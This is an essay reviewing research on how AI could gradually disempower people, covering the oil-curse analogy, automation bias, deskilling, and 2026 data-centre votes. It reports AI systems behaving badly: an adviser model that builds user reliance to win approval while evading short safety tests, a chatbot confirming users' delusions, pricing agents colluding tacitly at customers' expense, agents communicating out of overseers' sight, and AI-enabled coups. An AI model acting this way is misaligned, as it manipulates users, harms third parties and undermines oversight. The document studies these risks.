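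Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of an oil curse before the 1970s, but a clear curse from about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. Many oil states had also become somewhat more democratic over time, so oil looked harmless until Andersen and Ross compared them with other countries, where democracy had advanced much further.

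Their explanation matters for the analogy with AI. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The harm to democracy appeared only after the money began reaching the state. They admit they can't prove the connection, but the timing fits the rentier theory better than the idea that oil countries were always different.

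Most later research supports some version of the curse. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it varied widely across regions and institutions. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

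The effect is real but limited. Even in Kuwait, oil accounts for less than two points on a ten-point scale, so other factors must mostly determine whether a country is democratic. The evidence also mainly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Andersen and Ross note that, according to other studies, oil has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

Norway is the best-known example of an oil-rich country that stayed democratic. It had been a democracy for decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. In 1995 its fuel exports were 13% of GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, and it was still one of the most democratic countries in the world. People who hope that existing democracies would survive the automation of work can reasonably point to Norway.

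But Norway hasn't gone through anything like full automation. By Ross's estimate, fuel exports of that size should lower a country's rating by only about half a point. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, and the state still needs them as teachers, police officers and soldiers. Norway shows that a democracy can stay healthy when the state has large fuel revenue on top of taxes from people's work, which is much easier than staying healthy after those taxes have disappeared.

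### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the analogy to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people because people produce their income, and that this incentive will fade once AI produces that income instead. A company that can buy AI labor has less reason to train beginners, just as a state with oil revenue has less reason to build universities.

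In one respect, the comparison with oil understates the danger from AI. An oil state can avoid taxing its citizens, but it still has to hire people to run its ministries and protect its rulers. AI could do those jobs too, so a state with enough of it would not have to depend on its citizens for revenue, administration or security.

Other differences are more encouraging. A dictator can hire a foreign company to pump oil while the rest of the country stays poor, whereas AI could also be useful to ordinary people, who might start businesses with it or investigate their own government. Oil is also easy for a government to seize because it comes out of the ground in one place. How easily a government could seize AI depends on how much the best systems need huge computing centres, since it can send soldiers to those as easily as to an oil field.

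In the early oil industry that Andersen and Ross describe, private companies took most of the profit, and oil did democracy no measurable harm. If AI profits also stayed with private companies at first, a government might keep depending on its citizens for a while. A large tax on those profits would pay for redistribution, but it would also give the government the kind of independent income that seems to have harmed democracy in oil states. The comparison isn't exact, because the oil companies were mostly foreign and AI would reduce people's wages at the same time. Governments would still have to consider who controls the money from such a tax as well as how much it raises.

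### Governments that stop planning ahead

A government could also lose control without any change in its revenue. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that short-sighted policy could cause this in three stages. First, AI systems that select information that attracts attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow, serious problems. Governments then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies until they can no longer plan for the long term. By then, the systems that allocate resources are following goals that people set years earlier, and nobody has the expertise to revise them.

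A flood agency could go through all three stages. Each time a river floods, the government sends the agency's engineers to help with the rescue, which delays their work on the dams. The best engineers eventually leave for jobs where they can finish their work. After 20 years, software decides how to spend the flood budget, and it still protects the areas that mattered most when the government bought it. Citizens vote and the minister signs the budget, but no one in the ministry could draw up a different one.

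In Sahoo's simulations, governments lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years. Measures such as the right to contest a machine's decision delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly expertise disappears and how hard it is to rebuild, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The most doubtful assumption is that governments keep giving priority to visible crises. Many have set up central banks and pension funds so that the day's news doesn't drive some decisions. A disaster can also redirect money towards prevention. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch government spent decades working on sea defences.

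In the rentier analogy, an oil state neglects its citizens because it does not depend on them for revenue. Sahoo's argument adds the possibility that a government wants to serve its citizens but no longer knows how.

### Would anyone be in control?

Kaczynski expected the elite to gain whatever everyone else lost, and some recent writers agree. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a head of government or the leaders of an AI company could use AI to seize power. Coups have always required the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. A leader with enough loyal AI systems could do without them. This argument explains what Kaczynski's elite case did not, namely what rulers needed from other people and how machines could provide it.

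Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on a few people gaining power over everyone else. They consider it just as important that all humans, including rulers, could lose power to AI systems. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They would still sign everything, but AI systems would make the real choices, too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

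The disagreement is largely about whether the people at the top could check what their machines were doing. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that obeys the wrong people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each system may do roughly what its user asked while the combined result serves nobody. Both could happen in the same country. A president might use AI to get rid of disobedient generals and slow ministries, and later find that nobody is left who can explain the AI's advice.

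Officials who can refuse an order can also warn that it won't work, and dictators who surround themselves with obedient people often end up badly informed. AI systems might give more honest advice than frightened officials do, since they have no career or family to protect. But a ruler who had dismissed all the human experts would have no independent way to check whether the advice was honest.

Policies that reduce one of the two dangers can also increase the other. Making machines reliably obey the government seems sensible if the main fear is that they will escape human control. But machines that obey the head of government in everything are the worst kind to build if the aim is to prevent a coup. It would be safer if they refused illegal orders or also answered to parliament and the courts. This would leave more to the machines' judgement of what is legal, and so give up a little of the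 control that reliable obedience was meant to secure.

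## Do people who rely on machine decisions lose the ability to judge them?

Kaczynski thought the decisions machines make to keep society running would become too complex for people to check. People could also lose the ability to check them because their skills decline without practice, or because machines influence what they believe and want, so that they no longer see anything to object to.

The remedy depends on why people can no longer judge the machines' decisions. If a hospital's doctors have forgotten how to read X-rays, the hospital can retrain them. Retraining won't help if the decisions have become too complex for people to understand, and people whose wants have changed may not see why they should retrain. Kaczynski discusses changes in what people want only in the elite case, where rulers deliberately use propaganda and "treatment". In the dependence argument, people's wants stay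 the same and machines satisfy them.

### Making software look intelligent

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, argued instead that people defer to programs because companies call them smart, which can happen even when the problems are simple and the programs are not clever. In 1995, technology companies were promoting "intelligent agents", programs that would learn a person's interests and choose their news for them. Lanier objected in *Agents of Alienation* that such a program differs from an ordinary filter only in the psychology of its user. Users start to think of the program as a person, then of themselves as something like a computer, and finally limit themselves to what the software can represent. In one of his examples, a program classifies an interest in Balinese ritual as an interest in travel and recommends a travel game show. Lanier wrote that users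 who accept such guesses make themselves "dumb" so that the program looks smart.

Lanier would have been satisfied if users could see and edit the profile a program keeps of them. The program could do the same work, but people would take responsibility for the results and stop thinking of the program as an agent.

Seven months after Joy's essay, Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) applied the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart. Lanier pointed out that when the judge fails, the judge may have become less intelligent, though people usually conclude that the computer has become more so. He thought people lower themselves in this way whenever they put up with bad software. For example, Americans borrow money they don't need because doing so raises the credit ratings that software calculates.

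Lanier's credit example is weaker than he suggests. Someone who takes out a pointless loan to improve their credit rating may still think the rating program is stupid. They want a good rating because a bank will look at it before offering a mortgage. Their situation is more like Kaczynski's example of the car. But the credit example supports Lanier's main point that software can control how people behave without making good decisions.

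Lanier also replied to Joy directly, doubting that software would ever be good enough for Joy's scenarios. He was more afraid that technology would divide the very rich from everyone else. He concluded that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." Kaczynski expected people to have no practical choice eventually, but Lanier thought they could take responsibility back whenever they liked. Lanier was wrong about software, much of which AI now writes. His explanation of deference doesn't depend on that forecast, though, and better software may even make the problem harder to spot, because deferring to it is often sensible.

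### Students who ignored their gauges

Psychologists were testing something similar at the time. In November 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an automated aid when they could check for themselves. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students spent a little over an hour on a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

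Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before the pilots received a false warning of an engine fire, researchers reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not have been enough to justify it.

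The aid still improved the students' overall results. Those who had it responded correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that counted only total errors would therefore keep the aid, as Kaczynski's argument predicts. But the aid alone would have been right 88 times. The students using it caught five or six of its twelve mistakes but mishandled about five events that it had announced correctly. They therefore improved on the aid by less than one event in a hundred, and an employer might reasonably question whether that gain justified paying them to monitor it.

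Students without the aid noticed nearly all the same events, so complexity can't explain these errors. Lanier's explanation doesn't quite fit either, because the students underrated the aid. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. According to Skitka, students made more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching. People also tend to make less effort when they share a task with others. In a follow-up experiment, students missed nearly two of six unannounced events on average, whether they worked alone or in pairs.

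But people don't forget how to read a gauge in an hour, so the experiment shows that they may not use an ability they still have, which is different from losing it.

Research on doctors suggests that automation bias persists with modern AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained in AI. In another trial, doctors seem to have made too little use of good advice. GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases by itself, while doctors scored 74% without it and 76% with it. People who can't tell when a machine is right can go wrong by following it or by ignoring it, and both mistakes give a hospital a reason to stop asking for doctors' opinions.

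### Do skills decline?

Colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, has become the main test case for lost skills. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the four Polish centres where they worked introduced AI that points out possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

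That is a large drop in a few months, but the AI may not have caused all of it. The patients differed between the two periods, and although the researchers adjusted for known differences, there may have been others. Zhou also points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

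| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a small decline, but hardly one as large as in Poland.

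The two studies may not contradict each other. The Norwegian trial left out the smallest growths, which are probably the easiest to overlook. The Polish doctors also kept using AI for some of their patients, while the Norwegians stopped using it completely. Perhaps the Polish doctors had become used to help and searched less carefully without it. That would be closer to automation bias than to a lost skill, and they might have recovered quickly if they had stopped using AI entirely. Sánchez, whose review relies only on the Polish study for this question, already treats skill loss as unproven, and the Norwegian results seem to weaken the case for it further.

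Even if doctors lost the skill, hospitals could still judge the AI by its results. Laboratories examine the tissue that doctors remove, and cancers that appear later reveal what an examination missed. But a finance minister who asks an AI system whether a tax reform will work may wait ten years for evidence, and economists will then disagree about what the reform did. Lost skills are therefore most dangerous where results are slow or disputed, as they are for many of the decisions Kaczynski had in mind.

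### Ideas that no longer need people

The remaining possibility is that machines change what people believe and want. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture, this can happen without an elite intending it.

Recent accounts of gradual disempowerment treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, habits and values compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. Useful ideas, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas could spread too, but an idea that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear with them.

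Suppose a movement persuades its members to refuse all medical treatment, and a fifth of them die or leave each year. Every ten members recruit one new member a year. A movement of 1,000 then shrinks by 10% a year, has about 350 members left after ten years, and eventually loses 2,000 people in total. Now suppose AI systems do the recruiting instead and bring in 200 people a year, however many members are left. The movement stays at 1,000 members and loses 2,000 people every ten years while the systems keep running. The idea harms its followers as much as before, but the harm no longer stops it from spreading.

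Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over from people in creating culture, spreading it and selecting what survives. Ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on would then have an advantage, whether or not they benefited people. AI could also test variations of a message much faster than people can, and find the ones that exploit human weaknesses before societies learn to resist them. People took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they may have much less time to become wary of persuasive chatbots.

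In the milder outcome, human culture could flourish while machines produced most of the news, entertainment and education. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before, yet have little influence on the countries around them. In the worst outcome, people would become a resource in conflicts between ideas that they barely understood.

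Their best example so far is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of these, including models from other companies, will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. So a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through human culture. But Sydney still depended on people to spread it, which they did because they found it entertaining. Companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it, and such efforts still work.

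Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the old limit on harmful ideas was far from perfect, and some ideologies killed millions of people before they collapsed. They also acknowledge a deeper difficulty. Culture has always shaped what people want, so a change in people's values isn't by itself a sign that they have lost control of them. The argument still needs an explanation of how being talked into something by a machine differs from growing up in a particular society.

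### When advice becomes disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) propose that individuals are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view, which they send anyway because they are short of time.

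By this definition, following good advice is not disempowering. Doctors have a great deal of power over their patients because they control prescriptions and know more about the illness. This power could disempower patients, but it doesn't if the doctor is honest and respects their wishes. Losing a skill isn't disempowering either, unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still knows where the ship is and chooses where to go.

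Sharma and colleagues looked for this potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human rater's, though that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use.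 Sharma and colleagues point out that small percentages still mean many people. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that might seriously distort a user's view of reality.

When Claude misled people, it was usually by agreeing with what they already believed, for instance that a conspiracy was watching them, and seldom by inventing things. These people asked Claude to confirm their beliefs, and when it did, they built on its answers. Others repeatedly asked what to write to a partner, sent Claude's text word for word and immediately regretted it. In these conversations the users took the initiative, much as Lanier described, and no elite had planned it.

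In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was above average even where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted against their values, presumably because people notice an embarrassing message sooner than a mistaken belief.

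Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the sample of user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product, though the results were not favorable to it.

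The low rates are reassuring about individual users in 2025, but less reassuring about culture. The method picks out striking cases, such as delusions and people who let Claude run their lives. If millions of users each shifted slightly towards the same opinion because they consulted the same model, most of their conversations would look ordinary.

### An adviser that can only talk

Single conversations also can't show whether someone's reliance grows over the years. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of an AI system that can only give advice. Such a system seems safe because people are free to ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks for directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without them.

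The model makes four main assumptions:

- In some share of decisions, the person does what the adviser recommends. In the rest, they do what they would have done without any advice.
- Some answers make the person more reliant, so that they follow the advice more often in future.
- The adviser aims for approval after each answer, and people who rely on it more also approve more.
- The adviser can recommend anything that the person could have chosen alone.

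The adviser can therefore give the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the person more reliant. Oberman proves that an adviser that gives enough weight to future approval will start with answers that build reliance. In the simplest version of the model, where reliance never fades, it switches to the most useful answers once building more reliance no longer justifies giving less useful ones.

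In one example, an answer that builds reliance costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval immediately and earns up to 0.01 points in each later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. If *n* rounds are still to come, the first such answer earns back at most

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

In a conversation of 15 rounds, 14 remain after the first, and the sum is 0.097, slightly less than the cost. With 16 rounds, the sum is 0.102, slightly more than the cost. So the same adviser gives only useful answers in the shorter conversation but starts by building reliance in the longer one. A safety test that used only short conversations would not detect the reliance-building.

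Oberman also shows that checking an adviser once, before release, can't limit how much control people eventually lose, because their reliance can grow afterwards. A fixed cap on reliance would limit how much future control people lose, and erasing the adviser's memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

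The result depends on the assumption that reliance earns approval. The ratings of Claude conversations give this assumption some support, but ratings don't automatically determine how companies train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind used to train AI assistants and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers. Oberman's model leaves out people who treat advice as information. For example, a driver might infer from an odd recommendation that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route. Many people use advice this way, and the more they do, the less the result applies to them. But the model also leaves out declining skills and changing wants, which could make the loss worse.

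Oberman also disagrees with Sharma and colleagues about what power is. For Sharma and colleagues, a patient who follows an excellent doctor's advice in everything has lost nothing. Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure if the adviser turned against them, so a patient who has stopped thinking about treatment has lost power even if the doctor never takes advantage of it. Kaczynski worried about power in Oberman's sense. He accepted that the machines would decide well, and asked what people could do if they ever wanted something else.

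## Would society notice and resist?

People who rely on machines in their own lives can still object to what machines are doing to society, and they can organise. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked this. Within weeks of his essay, they wrote in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy could see a technological juggernaut but no controls, because he looked at technology in isolation. They argued that governments, courts, social movements and markets "shape, moderate and redirect" what a technology does.

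In the 1950s, futurists expected nuclear generators to become so small and cheap that every house would have one. That seemed plausible to anyone who considered only the engineering. But the industry slowed drastically because of protesters, worried scientists, regulators, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Genetically modified crops seemed just as unstoppable in early 1999. A year later, the agricultural company Cargill faced protests in poorer countries over its patents, its competitor Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting modified food. Brown and Duguid also mention Y2K, the flaw that would have made many computers misread the year 2000, as a danger that people averted by planning together.

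These cases are good evidence that people can slow or redirect a technology, but they fit Joy's main fears better than the dependence argument. Nuclear power had accidents that everyone could see, and countries that rejected it could burn coal. Customers of the power company whose software prevents power cuts have nothing comparable to protest about.

Resistance to genetically modified crops succeeded in some places and failed in others. European farmers still grow very few of them, while American farmers use modified seed for more than 90% of their maize and soya. Europe's refusal didn't stop the technology elsewhere, and European livestock eat a lot of imported modified soya. But competition hasn't forced European farmers to adopt it, partly because tariffs and subsidies protect them. A region willing to pay can apparently resist a technology for decades.

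Y2K was easier to deal with because each company that fixed its computers protected itself, whatever its rivals did. It also illustrates dependence, because nobody proposed switching the computers off, and companies had to find programmers who could still read the old code.

Brown and Duguid add that a warning can prevent what it predicts by prompting people to act. Thomas Malthus predicted that the population would outgrow its food supply, and H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid think both men helped prevent the outcomes they predicted, and that Joy might do the same. They give no evidence that Malthus's warning contributed much to the larger harvests that proved him wrong, so Y2K is a better example. The idea also offers little reassurance in advance, because a warning works only if people take it seriously, and people who trust society to respond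 have less reason to take it seriously.

### Can software pass a law or engineer a cartel?

Brown and Duguid also doubted that machines would soon rival people, and thought computer science was about as far as ever from giving a machine the common sense and social skills of a five-year-old. They wrote that robots and other artificial life would be no threat to society until they could do what people do together, such as "join a union, pass a law, engineer a cartel". The list is partly a joke, as it also includes singing in a choir, but researchers have since tested machines on some of its items.

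Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let two AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit. They didn't suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, which got the firms out of a prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. With one version of the instructions, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist owning both would have.

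To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some of the simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so reasoning about how to avoid retaliation seems to be part of the explanation. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the original experiment used.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion among AI sellers survives when the sellers differ or when there are more of them. In their experiments, "patient" agents aim for long-term profit and "impatient" ones for quick profit.

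| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |

Collusion was therefore fragile when there were many sellers, or when sellers had different aims or information. Fish and colleagues found that their result still held when agents differed in some ways, so researchers don't yet agree on how fragile collusion is. Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

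Cartels normally involve an agreement. These agents made none, but their customers would still pay cartel prices. Brown and Duguid assumed that software would need something like a social life to achieve this, but the agents did it without one. The lack of an agreement makes the practice harder to notice, because investigators have no meetings or messages to uncover. Regulators are still responding. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model would not count as complying with the law.

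Legislators increasingly use AI to draft laws, though people still pass them. In Kazakhstan, parliamentary deputies used an AI model built on more than 800,000 legal acts to draft a bill to protect children online, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*. The deputies say that they reviewed every proposal and that the AI makes no legal decisions. The Canadian province of Alberta first tried this with a law on whisky. According to Mondaq's *Distilled Law, Part 2*, the responsible minister considered it a suitable test because no lives depended on it.

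Such reviews preserve more control when people can carry them out thoroughly. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that legal experts needed two days to show that an AI tool had given one member wrong advice. Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a British government tool that sorted more than 50,000 public comments on water reform in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, which is less than 1.6 seconds per comment, so they can't have read them all.

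AI can also help outsiders check the government. Stokel-Walker describes an Estonian who built an AI tool that found mistakes in gambling legislation. The mistakes were costing the state about €2 million a month in lost taxes.

AI agents have shown a rudimentary ability to organise. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through a message board of their own.

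Brown and Duguid were therefore too confident about the limits of software. Their main point, that social forces steer technology, doesn't depend on that forecast, but it becomes less reassuring. They described lawmaking and debate as how society shapes its future. If software helps make laws, lawmaking is no longer a purely human check on software.

### Harms that accumulate

The same objection has returned in the debate about gradual disempowerment. One of its targets is the "accumulative" risk described in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which smaller harms build up until society collapses for good. The paper compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

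She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

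A healthier society might have found the same blackout disastrous but recovered from it. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore mainly about resilience, the ability to absorb a shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic supports her claim that a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent, since societies recovered.

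### Do these accounts leave out resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Feedback can also reduce the danger, as a thermostat turns the heating down when a room gets warmer. If people lose their jobs or privacy because of AI, they may organise and force governments to change course. Jedlička also expects Europe, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he doubts that all of humanity would slide towards the same outcome.

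Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could change society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", and it resembles Brown and Duguid's self-defeating warning on a much larger scale. But he is less optimistic than they are about the results. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and people who have lost their work or autonomy to it. He warns that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

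Jedlička's claim that the two accounts contain only harmful feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm allows for local recoveries, and she mentions feedback that may temporarily contain a crisis. Citizens in her account also resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. But neither account explains in any detail when resistance would succeed, which partly supports Jedlička's criticism.

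Jedlička's own examples don't fill the gap. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government sent soldiers and the mills kept their machines. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He also mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. They won rules on its use, but they had leverage because the studios still needed writers.

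Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to resist through institutions that face the same incentives as everyone else. A government that might restrict AI also wants the economic growth and military strength that AI brings, and companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion. The more of AI's benefits a restriction gives up, the greater the reward for evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

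They cite the tobacco industry, which influenced governments and public attitudes for decades. This example also supports Jedlička, because many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned cigarette advertising, and smoking declined. However, smoking never made voters less necessary to the state, so their ability to resist didn't weaken over those decades.

Much of the disagreement is about whether that would also be true of AI. Suppose people make all of a society's decisions at first, and each year companies and governments hand AI a tenth of the decisions people still make. Voters may be able to force them to return 5% of the delegated decisions each year. Or voters' power may shrink along with people's share of decisions, so that they could recover only 2.5% a year once people made half of the decisions. The table shows the share of decisions people would still make in each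 case.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No resistance** | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| **Resistance of constant strength** | 46% | 36% | 33% |
| **Resistance that weakens as people lose influence** | 42% | 21% | 7% |

Resistance of constant strength stops the decline in people's share of decisions at about a third, while weakening resistance only slows the decline. After ten years the two cases look almost the same, so a society can't tell from early successes which kind of resistance it has. Stronger resistance could work even if it weakened. If voters could at first take back 20% of the delegated decisions each year, people would keep about half of all decisions.

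Kulveit and colleagues therefore give a good reason to think resistance might fail, but they don't show that it must. Their reply is most convincing about resistance that begins after people have lost their economic importance. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. If people's power to resist had been shrinking all that time, the unrest might come too late.

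### What Americans voted against in 2026

The largest test so far came on 3 November 2026, when Americans in ten states voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures. Other counts differ slightly, but all show an overwhelming defeat for the industry. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, more than three quarters of voters supported complete bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

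The result counts against a simple version of Kulveit and colleagues' reply, in which companies use their money to buy the politics they want. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The figure comes from a group that opposes data centres, so it may be too high, but the companies clearly had more money and still lost. Citizens had started more than half of the measures. However, companies have fewer opportunities to influence such votes than ordinary politics, because voters decide directly and legislators can't weaken the proposal later. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that AI companies had also spent millions of dollars on both sides of Ohio's election races.

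The measures mostly dealt with the side effects of AI. According to National Law Review, many capped a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others protected farmland, required local consent or paused construction, sometimes for 180 days. Campaigners and reporters describe voters worried about electricity bills, noise and pollution. None of these measures restricts which decisions a company or government may leave to AI.

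Suppose a town limits the size of the data centre that runs the power company's software. The company can rent computers in the next county and keep its control room empty. If it also paid for its own electricity and made the building quieter, most of the opposition might disappear. National Law Review similarly advises developers to pay for their own infrastructure and talk to residents early.

Local bans on data centres have had little effect so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual cap. Companies that already own data centres may benefit from limits on new ones,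 because the limits protect them from competition.

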